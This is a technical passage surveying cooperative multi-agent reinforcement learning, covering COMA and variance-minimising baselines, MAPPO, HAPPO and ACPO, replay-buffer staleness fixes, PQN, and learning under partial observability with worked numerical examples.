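Foerster and colleagues designed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) to give each agent its own advantage. A centralised critic estimates the value of the joint action, and the baseline averages over what agent $i$ might have done while keeping its team-mates' actions fixed:

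$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b \in \mathbb{A}_i} \pi_i(b \mid h_i) \, Q(s, b, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

COMA's counterfactual baseline is based on difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Difference rewards normally require extra simulations and a sensible default action. COMA uses its critic instead of the simulations, and the agent's own policy instead of the default action.

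In the game that VDN's sum fits exactly, agent 1 adds 3 to the reward by playing B and agent 2 adds 2. If both agents choose A or B with equal probability, the average reward is 2.5. The table compares the ordinary advantage with COMA's:

| Joint action | Reward | Reward minus 2.5 | COMA advantage, agent 1 | COMA advantage, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| (A, B) | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
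| (B, A) | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| (B, B) | 5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

After (A, B), the ordinary advantage makes both agents less likely to repeat their actions, although agent 2 made the better choice. COMA gives agent 2 a baseline of 1, the average of 0 and 2, so the reward of 2 makes its action more likely. Agent 1's baseline is 3.5, the average of 2 and 5, so its advantage is negative.

In this game COMA removes all the noise from the team-mate's choice, because the reward is the sum of the two agents' contributions. In Rashid and colleagues' game with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8, agent 1's advantage for playing B is 0.5 if agent 2 plays A and 3.5 if agent 2 plays B, so some noise remains.

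The critic takes the team-mates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions, so the number of outputs does not grow with team size. But the advantage depends entirely on the critic's estimates, so a poor critic can push the actors' policies in the wrong direction.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles in which units could see only as far as they could shoot. They compared it with a version that had the same kind of centralised Q-critic but used a learned $V(s)$ as the baseline. COMA had the higher average win rate in every battle, at 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% against 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in three of the four.

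### The baseline with the least variance

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise team-mates can add. They compared a gradient estimate based on the joint action's value with one that uses the average value of agent $i$'s own action. Assuming exact critics and agents that see the state, the extra variance is at most

$$\frac{B_i^2}{1 - \gamma^2} \sum_{j \neq i} \epsilon_j^2$$

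where $B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ is the largest size of agent $j$'s advantage. This bound grows linearly with the number of agents. For COMA, the sum reduces to $\epsilon_i^2$, so the bound no longer depends on the size of the team. What remains comes from the agent's own exploration, and can be large if a single action by one agent could rescue or ruin the team's effort.

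Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises the variance:

$$b^*(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[ Q(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2 \big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[ \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2 \big]}$$

It gives more weight to actions that would produce large gradients, which are often the rare actions. To reduce computation, the practical version measures the gradient with respect to the policy network's final outputs instead of all its parameters.

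In one example, an agent has three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, while the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The variance of the gradient estimate is about 1,300 with no baseline, 1,000 with COMA's and 670 with the optimal one. Adding the optimal baseline to multi-agent PPO reduced the variation in gradient size by two thirds in one StarCraft battle, but by only about 9% in a robot-control task with six agents.

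Reducing variance does not always speed up learning. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, found that, in single-agent problems, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can approach the best action more slowly and less steadily than one trained with an ordinary value baseline. The baseline determines which sampled actions the update reinforces. With no baseline and only positive rewards, for example, even a poor action becomes more likely each time the agent tries it. Baselines that give the same average gradient can therefore make the policy change in very different ways during training.

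### The PPO training loop

COMA reduces the noise in each update, while PPO limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, give pseudocode for a recurrent version of MAPPO. IPPO follows the same loop, but its critic takes only local information:

1. Initialise an actor with parameters $\psi$ and a critic with parameters $\theta$. Similar agents usually share both networks.
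2. Run the current policies in several copies of the environment. Record the observations, actions, rewards and critic inputs, along with the probability of each chosen action, the critic's estimates and the recurrent states of both networks.
3. For each agent and step, compute the advantage $\hat{A}$ with GAE and a value target $y$, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.
4. Cut the sequences into chunks, typically of ten steps, and keep the recorded recurrent states from the start of each chunk.
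5. Make several passes over the batch. In each pass, run the networks through the chunks and compute the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the chosen action:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi_\psi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\psi_{\text{old}}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

   Adjust $\psi$ by gradient ascent on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \min\big( w_i \hat{A}_i, \; \text{clip}(w_i, 1 - c, 1 + c) \, \hat{A}_i \big) \Big] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[ \text{Ent}(\pi_\psi(\cdot \mid h_i)) \big]$$

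   where $c$ is the clipping range and the entropy term rewards randomness to encourage exploration. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \max\big( (V_\theta - y)^2, \; (\text{clip}(V_\theta, V_{\text{old}} - c, V_{\text{old}} + c) - y)^2 \big) \Big]$$

6. Discard the batch and go back to step 2.

The maximum in the critic's loss stops the critic from moving far towards its target on one batch. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) prints a minimum instead, which would not have this effect.

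Training on chunks saves memory and computation. MAPPO starts each chunk from the recorded hidden state, which is only a few updates out of date, rather than from an empty one, as some recurrent Q-networks do. But the gradient stops at the start of the chunk, so the network gets little direct training in retaining information for longer than one chunk.

Yu and colleagues also normalise the value targets using a running mean and standard deviation, because returns can change greatly as the team improves. In one particle-world task, returns ranged from below −200 to 0. The critic learns the normalised targets, and the algorithm converts its outputs back to the original scale before computing advantages. Normalisation never harmed training in their tests and was essential in the particle-world task.

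### What clipping does for team-mates

Suppose an agent chose an action with probability 0.5, the advantage was positive, and $c = 0.2$. Once the probability passes 0.6, that sample no longer pushes it higher. If the advantage was negative, the sample stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.4. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the objective keeps the gradient active so that later passes can correct it.

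This makes the environment change more gradually for a team-mate. In the game with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8, agent 1 can expect 4.5 from playing B when agent 2 plays B half the time, and 5.2 when agent 2 plays B 60% of the time. If agent 2 were a greedy Q-learner, its switch from A to B would raise agent 1's expected reward for B from near 1 to near 8.

Clipping does not strictly limit how far an action's probability can move, because updates from other samples can move it further. It also applies to each agent separately, so if ten agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

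The experiments confirm that small policy updates help. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did poorly on all six StarCraft battles they tested when they removed both policy and value clipping, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. Yu and colleagues got the best results with a clipping range below 0.2 and, on difficult tasks, no more than ten passes over each batch, although tens of passes are common in single-agent control. Updating on the whole batch instead of splitting it gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft battles.

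Both groups suggest that small policy updates work by reducing non-stationarity. That is plausible, but clipping also helps a single agent in an environment that doesn't change, and neither study included a single-agent control to separate the two effects.

### How IPPO and MAPPO became standard

Before 2020, most research on cooperative agents used off-policy methods, partly because on-policy methods were thought to need too much data. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then showed that IPPO could match or beat QMIX on several hard StarCraft battles without using the true state. Yu and colleagues tested PPO on four benchmarks (StarCraft, particle worlds, simulated football and the card game Hanabi) and concluded that, with suitable settings, it was a strong baseline and often needed no more data than off-policy methods.

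The two studies also show how much the implementation matters. For the StarCraft battle corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues listed win rates of 80% for IPPO and 0% for MAPPO, the latter taken from an early study of the method. Yu and colleagues later reported 98.4% for IPPO and 100% for MAPPO, but the critic's input and many settings had changed.

This supports the objection that tuning explains part of the gains. Yu and colleagues state that they searched equally widely when tuning MAPPO, QMIX and MADDPG, but their published search ranges for StarCraft cover seven settings for MAPPO and five for QMIX. MAPPO's final clipping range, number of passes and network type vary from battle to battle, while for QMIX only the scale of the initial weights varies. Some of MAPPO's advantage may therefore come from fitting its settings to each battle.

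MAPPO's results also depend heavily on parameter sharing. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on the battle MMM2 and from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z. The competing methods shared parameters too, so sharing did not give MAPPO an unfair advantage, but the scores are weak evidence about performance in teams whose members cannot share a network.

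The number of samples that on-policy training needs varies by task. In StarCraft, MAPPO collects 3,200 steps from eight parallel games, makes 5 to 15 passes over them and discards them, while QMIX keeps its latest 5,000 episodes. With at most ten million steps of training, MAPPO won 90.6% of games on MMM2 and QMIX won 87.5%. With shorter training, MAPPO's win rate dropped to 51.6% but QMIX's only to 82.8%. On corridor, however, MAPPO still won 93.8% with the shorter training. Some tasks need far more data. The Hanabi agents trained for up to ten billion steps, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on physical robots.

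### Updating agents in sequence

MAPPO's clipped objective corrects for changes in policy using only agent $i$'s own ratio. But the whole team generated the data used to estimate each agent's advantage, so a full correction requires the ratio for the joint action, which is the product of all the agents' ratios. At the start of the first pass, every ratio is 1 and Peshkin and colleagues' result applies. In later passes, the team-mates' policies have changed and the objective becomes biased, which is another reason to make few passes.

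Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) updates the agents one at a time and multiplies each agent's advantage by the ratios of those that have already updated. The method relies on an identity that Kuba and colleagues proved, which splits the joint advantage into a sequence:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, a_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the benefit of agent $i$'s action given the actions of the agents before it, averaged over the later agents' possible actions. If every agent improves its own term while taking the earlier agents' new policies into account, the joint policy improves. However, the product of ratios can become very noisy. If nine agents have already updated, the tenth multiplies its advantage by about 5.2 when all their ratios are 1.2, and by about 0.13 when they are all 0.8.

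HAPPO is also guaranteed only to converge to a Nash equilibrium. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na et al., 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C and −20 if they differ. If each agent starts by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each, its expected payoff is −5 for A and −12 for C. Both independent and alternating updates end with the agents choosing A.

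Agent-chained policy optimisation (ACPO) treats the agents' simultaneous choices as a sequence. Agent 2 doesn't see agent 1's action, but if both agents see the state and agent 2 has a copy of agent 1's policy, agent 2 can compute the probabilities of agent 1's actions and respond to them. Agent 1 can then value committing to C at 20, because agent 2 would respond with C. In small, fully observable problems, an exact version of this procedure converges to the best joint policy.

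The practical version combines this with PPO. Each critic takes the earlier agents' action probabilities as extra input, and the temporal-difference errors form a chain:

$$\delta_i = \gamma' V_{i+1} - V_i \;\; (i < n), \qquad \delta_n = r + \gamma' V_1' - V_n, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma^{1/n}$$

where $V_1'$ is agent 1's value at the next step. If every agent saw the state and the critics were exact, all the errors before the last would be zero, because the state already determines the action probabilities. The last error would be the same as MAPPO's. Any improvement over MAPPO must therefore depend on something else, such as how the chain affects imperfect critics or how much weight it gives to later errors.

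Matsunaga and colleagues ran ACPO with MAPPO's settings unchanged, so tuning is unlikely to explain its gains. ACPO collected and delivered more items than MAPPO and HAPPO in every warehouse task, and its lead was greatest with eight or twelve robots. It also had a higher average return than HAPPO in all five battles from a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. When they kept the extra inputs but removed the chained advantages, performance fell back close to MAPPO's.

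ACPO's optimality guarantee no longer applies when agents have private observations, as in Dec-Tiger, because they cannot calculate each other's action probabilities. ACPO instead trains a network to predict the earlier agents' action probabilities from an agent's own history. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) avoids these predictions by letting the actors exchange information at every step, but its agents can no longer act independently. ACPO keeps execution decentralised, although the number of predictions grows with the square of the team size.

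## Whether stored experience stays useful while team-mates learn

MADQN, QMIX and MADDPG all train on stored experience. If an agent's team-mates are learning too, a stored reward may reflect behaviour they no longer show.

### How a buffer can give the wrong answer

Consider again the game in which two agents earn 10 if both turn left, 5 if both turn right and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 used to turn left 20% of the time and now does so 90% of the time. Agent 1 learns independently and has tried both directions equally often. If 90% of the plays in its buffer date from before the change, the average rewards are:

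| Plays used | Agent 1 turns left | Agent 1 turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Old plays only | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Whole buffer | 2.7 | 3.65 |
| New plays only | 9.0 | 0.5 |

A Q-network trained on the whole buffer would choose right, which now earns 0.5 on average instead of 9. Even if agent 1 keeps trying both directions equally often, the network will rate right above left until new episodes make up about 19% of the buffer. With a buffer of 5,000 episodes, that takes about 950 episodes. By then, agent 2 may have learned from agent 1's right turns and switched back.

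The game has no hidden state, so the error comes entirely from agent 2's learning. An agent without a buffer would also lag behind its team-mate, but only by the time it takes to adjust its own estimates.

### Correcting old data with importance weights

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep the buffer. One is to give each stored experience a weight that depends on how likely the team-mates would be to act the same way now. If the agents see the state, the values that agent $i$ should learn satisfy

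$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s) \Big[ R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \mathbf{a}, s') \max_b Q_i(s', b) \Big]$$

The team-mates' joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}$ is the only part of the environment here that changes during training. The algorithm therefore stores the probability of the team-mates' actions at the time of collection, $t_k$, with each experience $k$. When it replays the experience at time $t_r$, it uses the weighted loss

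$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = \sum_k \frac{\boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}^{t_r}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)}{\boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}^{t_k}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)} \big( y_k - Q_i(s, a_i) \big)^2$$

In the left-right game, an old play in which agent 2 turned left gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and one in which it turned right gets 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. With these weights, the old plays alone give the correct values of 9 and 0.5.

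The ratios can become extremely large, which makes training noisy. Foerster and colleagues therefore clip them to between 0.01 and 2, take the $(n-1)$th root to allow for the number of team-mates, and divide by a running average. Clipping reduces noise but adds bias. In the example, it would lower the weight of 4.5 to 2, and the old plays would give values of 8 and 1. These are slightly wrong, but turning left still has the higher value.

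Private observations cause a further problem, because team-mates' earlier actions affect what an agent can infer from its own history, as in Dec-Tiger. The ratio corrects only for their current actions. Multiplying the ratios from all earlier steps would in principle correct for the earlier actions too, but such products quickly become very noisy. The method also needs the team-mates' policies during training, so agents that must learn without sharing information cannot use it.

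### Fingerprints

The other proposal leaves the old data unweighted and gives the network an input that indicates when each experience was collected. It builds on hyper Q-learning, in which each agent's Q-function takes an estimate of its team-mates' policies as input. This makes the environment stationary again, but when those policies are deep networks, they have far too many parameters to use as input.

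Foerster and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to tell apart the policies that produced the data in its buffer. These policies form a single path through training, so a low-dimensional "fingerprint" can mark the position along it. They use the exploration rate $\epsilon$ and the training iteration $e$, which turns the Q-function into

$$Q_i(h_i, \epsilon, e, a_i)$$

In the left-right game, the network could learn a value of 2 for turning left with an early fingerprint and 9 with the current one, and the agent would act on the 9. Agents that train in step and follow the same exploration schedule already have the same iteration number and exploration rate without communicating, so fingerprints require less shared information than importance weights. However, the iteration number keeps rising after the policies have settled, so the network has to learn that many different fingerprints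 correspond to the same value.

### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on StarCraft battles between equal teams of three or five marines, where each agent saw only the area around its own unit. The reward was the damage done to the enemy, plus the team's remaining health at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. They trained a feed-forward network, which used only the current observation, and a recurrent one.

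Replay with no correction for age did better than no replay in every case. Without a buffer, the networks overfitted to the greedy policy once exploration became rare. Fingerprints greatly improved the feed-forward network's results, while importance weights improved them only slightly. As $\epsilon$ fell, most of the weights shrank to about $\epsilon$ or less, so few stored experiences had much influence. Combining the two methods gave no further improvement.

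With the recurrent network, neither method helped in the three-marine battle, though fingerprints clearly helped in the five-marine one. Foerster and colleagues explain that the history reveals much about the stage of training, because units move almost at random early in training. To check this, they trained a linear model to predict $\epsilon$ from the recurrent network's internal state halfway through an episode. It predicted $\epsilon$ reasonably well even when the network had trained without fingerprints.

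Memory can therefore reduce the harm from outdated data, as long as the agent's history contains evidence of how its team-mates behaved when the data was collected. If the agent cannot see its team-mates, its history may lack this evidence, and a fingerprint is more likely to help.

The evidence on whether replay helps independent learners is mixed. The tests do not support the strongest objection, that obsolete data makes replay useless for them, but Amato describes an early method that performed worse with replay than without it.

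### Replaying the same moments together

Amato attributes the problem in that case to agents learning from different episodes. Suppose two joint actions, (A, A) and (B, B), are equally good and all others are worse. If one agent replays an episode in which (A, A) succeeded while the other replays one in which (B, B) succeeded, the first agent's update favours A and the second's favours B.

To prevent this, Omidshafiei and colleagues developed concurrent experience replay trajectories. Each agent stores only its own observations and actions, indexed by episode and time step. Before training, the agents set their random number generators to the same seed, so they can draw the same episodes and time steps without communicating. Both agents then replay the success with (A, A) at the same time.

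The agents train on short windows of experience. A window can start before the episode begins or run past its end, with the missing steps left out of the loss, so that every step has an equal chance of being used. Omidshafiei and colleagues found this especially important for learning quickly when the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

They tested the method on grids where agents must capture moving targets at the same moment. Their agents also used hysteretic learning, which shrinks downward updates. On an 8 × 8 grid with two agents and one fully visible target, the hysteretic agents averaged a return of 0.76, compared with 0.05 for ordinary recurrent Q-learners. In a harder version, each agent had its own target, and the targets were hidden 30% of the time. The ordinary learners became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and failed on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids, while the hysteretic agents did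 well on all three.

These comparisons show the benefit of hysteretic learning, but none of them compares concurrent with separate sampling, so the case for concurrent replay rests mainly on the argument about matching updates. Concurrent replay also doesn't make the data any newer. In the left-right game, both agents would replay the same old plays, and agent 1 would still overvalue turning right.

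### Does a joint-action critic solve the problem?

Lowe and colleagues justify MADDPG's joint-action critic with the identity

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \boldsymbol{\pi}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \boldsymbol{\pi}')$$

for any two joint policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$. In the left-right game, a stored play in which both agents turned left and earned 10 is still correct, however rarely agent 2 turned left at the time.

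Learning joint values from stored joint actions handles the problem of old rewards and transitions well, and it is not specific to actor-critic methods. VDN and QMIX do it too, although their restricted mixers cannot represent every joint value function. The relevant difference is therefore whether a method learns individual or joint values.

But the actors can still learn the wrong behaviour because their updates use the team-mates' stored actions, as in Peng and colleagues' number-picking game. In the left-right game, averaging a perfect critic's values over agent 2's stored actions would favour right (3.65) over left (2.7).

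The identity also requires the true state $s$, or something equally informative. The joint history $\mathbf{h}$ is enough, because the probability of each state given all agents' past actions and observations does not depend on the policies that chose the actions. Lowe and colleagues, however, allow the critic to receive only the agents' current observations, which reveal most of the state in some of their tasks but not in general.

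In Dec-Tiger, stored experience can mislead the critic. Suppose both agents have just heard "left", and the critic estimates the value of opening the right-hand door together. If both agents listened on the first step, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and the expected reward is about +17.9. If either agent had just opened a door, the sounds were noise, and the expected reward is −15. While the agents act at random, they open at least one door on eight steps out of nine, and the expected reward averages about −9.8.

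A critic that receives only current observations cannot distinguish these cases. Data from early training would train it to predict −9.8, even after the agents had learned to begin by listening. Amato recommends giving the critic histories. The same error could affect a single agent without memory, because changes in its own behaviour change what an observation implies. Adding the team-mates' actions to the input does not replace the missing history that causes the error.

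Valid data can also become less relevant as the team improves, because the buffer may mostly contain situations the team no longer reaches. Much of the network's training is then on those situations.

### Outdated memory states

Recurrent networks add a difficulty unrelated to team-mates. When an algorithm trains on steps 31 to 40 of a stored episode, it can start from the internal state saved when the agent acted, as MAPPO does, instead of an empty one. The network's weights have changed only a few times since then in MAPPO, but they may have changed thousands of times when the episode comes from a large replay buffer. If a unit's value of +1 used to mean "heard left" and now means "heard right", the stored state gives the network wrong information.

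The usual remedy is burn-in. The algorithm runs the current network through some of the preceding steps, such as steps 11 to 30, without training on them, then starts training at step 31 from the resulting internal state. This refreshes the summary of steps 11 to 30, but information from the first ten steps must still come from an old stored state or is lost. Replaying the whole episode from the beginning avoids the problem but takes more computation. Foerster and colleagues did this in their StarCraft tests.

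### Target networks that lag behind

With several learners, a slowly changing target network can also keep values that reflect the team-mates' old behaviour. Suppose an earlier action leads to the left-right game, and there is no discounting. If an independent learner copied its target network when agent 2 turned left 20% of the time, that network gives reaching the game a value of 4, the old value of turning right. Reaching the game is now worth 9, so even a new experience would produce a target that is 5 too low.

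A single agent's target network is also out of date, but the quantity it estimates stays fixed, whereas learning team-mates change that quantity.

The lag in MADDPG has two sources, because Lowe and colleagues use delayed copies of both the critic and all the actors. If both agents have recently switched from right to left, the delayed actors may still choose right. The target for reaching the game would then be 5 instead of 10, even if the critic valued every joint action correctly. When the target networks move 1% of the way towards the current ones at each update, the old parameters still have half the weight after 69 updates. Moving the target networks further at each update would reduce the lag, but it would also reduce the stability they provide.

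### Learning values without a buffer or a target network

Value-based learning does not have to use either device. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, remove both in their parallelised Q-network, or PQN. It collects a short stretch of experience from many copies of the environment at once, makes a few passes over it and discards it, much as PPO does. The targets, computed backwards from the end of each stretch, are

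$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \Big[ \lambda \, y_{t+1} + (1 - \lambda) \max_b Q_\theta(h_{t+1}, b) \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ plays the same role as in GAE. If the stretch ends before the episode does, the last target starts from the network's estimate of what follows.

PQN is still off-policy in a limited sense, since it explores $\epsilon$-greedily while its targets assume greedy actions. But each batch contains only recent behaviour and recent recurrent states. In the left-right game, the first full batch after agent 2's change would give values of 9 and 0.5. Parallel copies of the environment supply the varied experience that would otherwise have to come from a replay buffer. The StarCraft agents trained without replay had no such source of variety, which may explain why they did badly.

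PQN uses layer normalisation for stability, rescaling a hidden layer's outputs so that they cannot grow without limit. Gallici and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with this normalisation and a small penalty on large weights converges without a target network, even on off-policy data. This removes one reason for using target networks, but the proof assumes data from a fixed distribution and a single agent that sees the state, so it gives no guarantee for a team whose members are all learning.

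The multi-agent version, PQN-VDN, adds the agents' values as VDN does. Gallici and colleagues compared it with other methods, using ten training runs each:

- On nine maps in SMAX, a fast version of the StarCraft benchmark, it had a higher win rate than MAPPO and QMIX. It learned to coordinate on the hardest maps in about 10 minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX.
- In Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together, it did better than PPO and than VDN with a replay buffer.
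- In two-player Hanabi, it averaged 24 points out of 25 and needed far less data than MAPPO.

These results show that a value-based method can compete without stored experience, but not how much the team gained from avoiding old data, because PQN-VDN also differs from ordinary VDN in its normalisation and multi-step targets. Gallici and colleagues tested a version of PQN with a buffer of one million experiences. It reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train, probably because reading from such a large buffer is slow. That test used a single agent, so it could not measure the effect of team-mates' outdated behaviour.

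Dropping the buffer also saves memory, especially with larger teams. In SMAX, the buffer grows with the square of the number of agents, and with 20 agents it can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card.

Later results are less favourable to PQN-VDN. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) compared it with IPPO, MAPPO and HyperMARL-IPPO in ALEM, a survival game in which agents mine, build and fight together. HyperMARL-IPPO, a version of IPPO that uses hypernetworks, performed best. The agents receive individual rewards by default, so this is not a Dec-POMDP. They also tuned the PPO methods on the hard setting with five runs per configuration, but tuned PQN-VDN on the easy setting with three. PQN-VDN's performance depended on details such as the type of recurrent layer and whether the inputs were normalised.

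It is also unclear how many parallel environments PQN needs. In simple single-agent games, Gallici and colleagues found that it could learn with a few but clearly benefited from more. However, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found no significant performance gain from adding environments. In SMAX, PQN-VDN used 128 parallel environments, which is easy in a simulator but not with physical robots. A team that can collect only one episode at a time has a stronger reason to keep its old data, even if some of it is misleading.

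## How incomplete observations distort learned values

An agent can learn the wrong values when its input leaves out something that affects its rewards, even if its data is fresh and its team-mates have stopped learning. This can happen to an agent acting alone. Agents with memory are also at risk if they train on short windows of experience, or if their recurrent networks have not learned to keep the relevant information.

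*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates two losses. The policy-class gap is the difference between the best policy the agent can represent and the best policy possible without limits on representation. The learning gap is the further loss when training settles on a policy worse than the best one the agent can represent. Extra memory can shrink the policy-class gap by making better policies possible, but it does not necessarily shrink the learning gap, which depends on the values that steer training.

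Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes. A fast method that always finds this policy is therefore very unlikely to exist.

### Two states that look the same

State aliasing occurs when different states produce the same observation. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave a minimal example with two states, two actions and a single observation. Action A is right in state 1, and action B is right in state 2. The right action earns +1 and switches the state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

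| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Always B | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, beginning with A | +10 | +8 | +9 |

An agent that always chooses A is right at most once, because after the first step it stays in state 2. Alternating works because A leads to state 2 and B leads to state 1, whichever state came before. An agent that remembers its last action therefore knows the state from the second step onwards, and no policy can do better than +9 from an unknown start.

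Without memory, an agent that chooses A with probability $p$ has an expected return of $-9(1 - 2p)^2$ from a random start, so it does best by choosing A with probability $1/2$. The policy-class gap is 9 if the agent may act at random and 18 if it must always make the same choice. Scaling up the rewards can make both gaps arbitrarily large.

Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic policy, but only if agents use their full histories. When they remember less, a stochastic policy can be better, which gives an actor that samples its actions an advantage over greedy Q-learning. In this example, even an actor trained with a one-step critic would learn to choose A and B with equal probability. Because there is only one observation, the critic's estimate is the same at every step, so the update compares only the immediate rewards of A and B. If the agent chooses A less than half the time, state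 1 is more common, A earns more on average, and the update makes A more likely.

Randomness does not always help as much. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) searched for the best memoryless policy in a task where the agent sees only whether its state number is odd or even. The best stochastic policy was hardly better than the best deterministic one.

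### What Q-learning converges to

Let $m$ be whatever the agent's network receives or remembers, such as the current observation or a window of recent ones. Q-learning treats $m$ as if it were Markov, meaning that it contains everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. When it isn't, Singh and colleagues and later Sinha and colleagues showed that Q-learning with a table can still converge, provided that a fixed exploratory policy $\mu$ generates the data. The limit satisfies

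$$Q(m, a) = \sum_s P_\mu(s \mid m) \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{m'} P(m' \mid s, m, a) \max_b Q(m', b) \Big]$$

The weight $P_\mu(s \mid m)$ is the fraction of time the world is in state $s$ when the agent's input is $m$. Both these weights and the learned values depend on how the agent explores. When $m$ identifies the state, any policy that keeps trying every action leads to the same values.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent chooses B 95% of the time. The world is then in state 1 for 95% of the time, so A earns +0.9 on average and B earns −0.9. Q-learning converges to a value of 9 for A and 7.2 for B, although always choosing A is really worth −9. If the agent switches to choosing A 95% of the time, the two values swap. If it chooses both actions equally often, both values are 0, and a greedy policy that always picks the same action still earns −9.

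Here the agent's own behaviour shifts the values, as team-mates' learning does. Sinha and colleagues' proof does not cover $\epsilon$-greedy learning, in which the exploratory policy changes with the values.

Bootstrapping causes a further error. Singh and colleagues describe a task in which two observations, X and Y, both lead to a third, Z, with no reward on the way. After Z, the agent receives a reward of 2 if it came through X and nothing if it came through Y. If both routes are equally common and there is no discounting, the average value of Z is 1. One-step learning assigns this value to both X and Y, although their correct values are 2 and 0. More data would not help, because the target uses the same value of Z for both routes.

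### Using a step counter as memory

Periodic agent-state Q-learning lets the agent alternate by giving it several Q-functions and using them in rotation. With period $L$, the algorithm updates the function for phase $\ell$ using the function for the next phase:

$$Q^{\ell}(m, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha) \, Q^{\ell}(m, a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_b Q^{\ell + 1}(m', b) \Big]$$

After phase $L - 1$, the rotation returns to phase 0. In the two-state example, suppose the agent explores by choosing A 80% of the time on even steps and B 80% of the time on odd steps. The world is then in state 2 on 80% of odd steps, so B has the higher value on odd steps, while A has the higher value on even steps. The greedy policy alternates between A and B and earns +9. If the agent instead chose A 80% of the time on every step, B would have the higher value in both phases, and the greedy policy would earn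 −9.

Sinha and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a task with six states and two observations. The best deterministic policy that used only the current observation had a return of 2.633, and the best one that alternated between two such policies (period 2) had a return of 6.793. Learning with period 2 produced returns of 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532 under three different exploratory policies. Alternating therefore raised the best achievable return, but with two of the three exploratory policies, the learned policy did worse than the best policy that didn't alternate.

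A step counter can also replace a long memory. In another of their examples, an agent learns at the start of a corridor whether to turn up or down at the far end. Every cell of the corridor looks the same, so a sliding window has to be longer than the corridor. A policy with period 3 solves the task for a corridor of any even length. If the goal is down, the agent waits one step before setting off. For either goal, it then repeatedly moves two cells and waits one step. It reaches the junction in a different phase for each goal, so it can use the phase to decide which way to turn.

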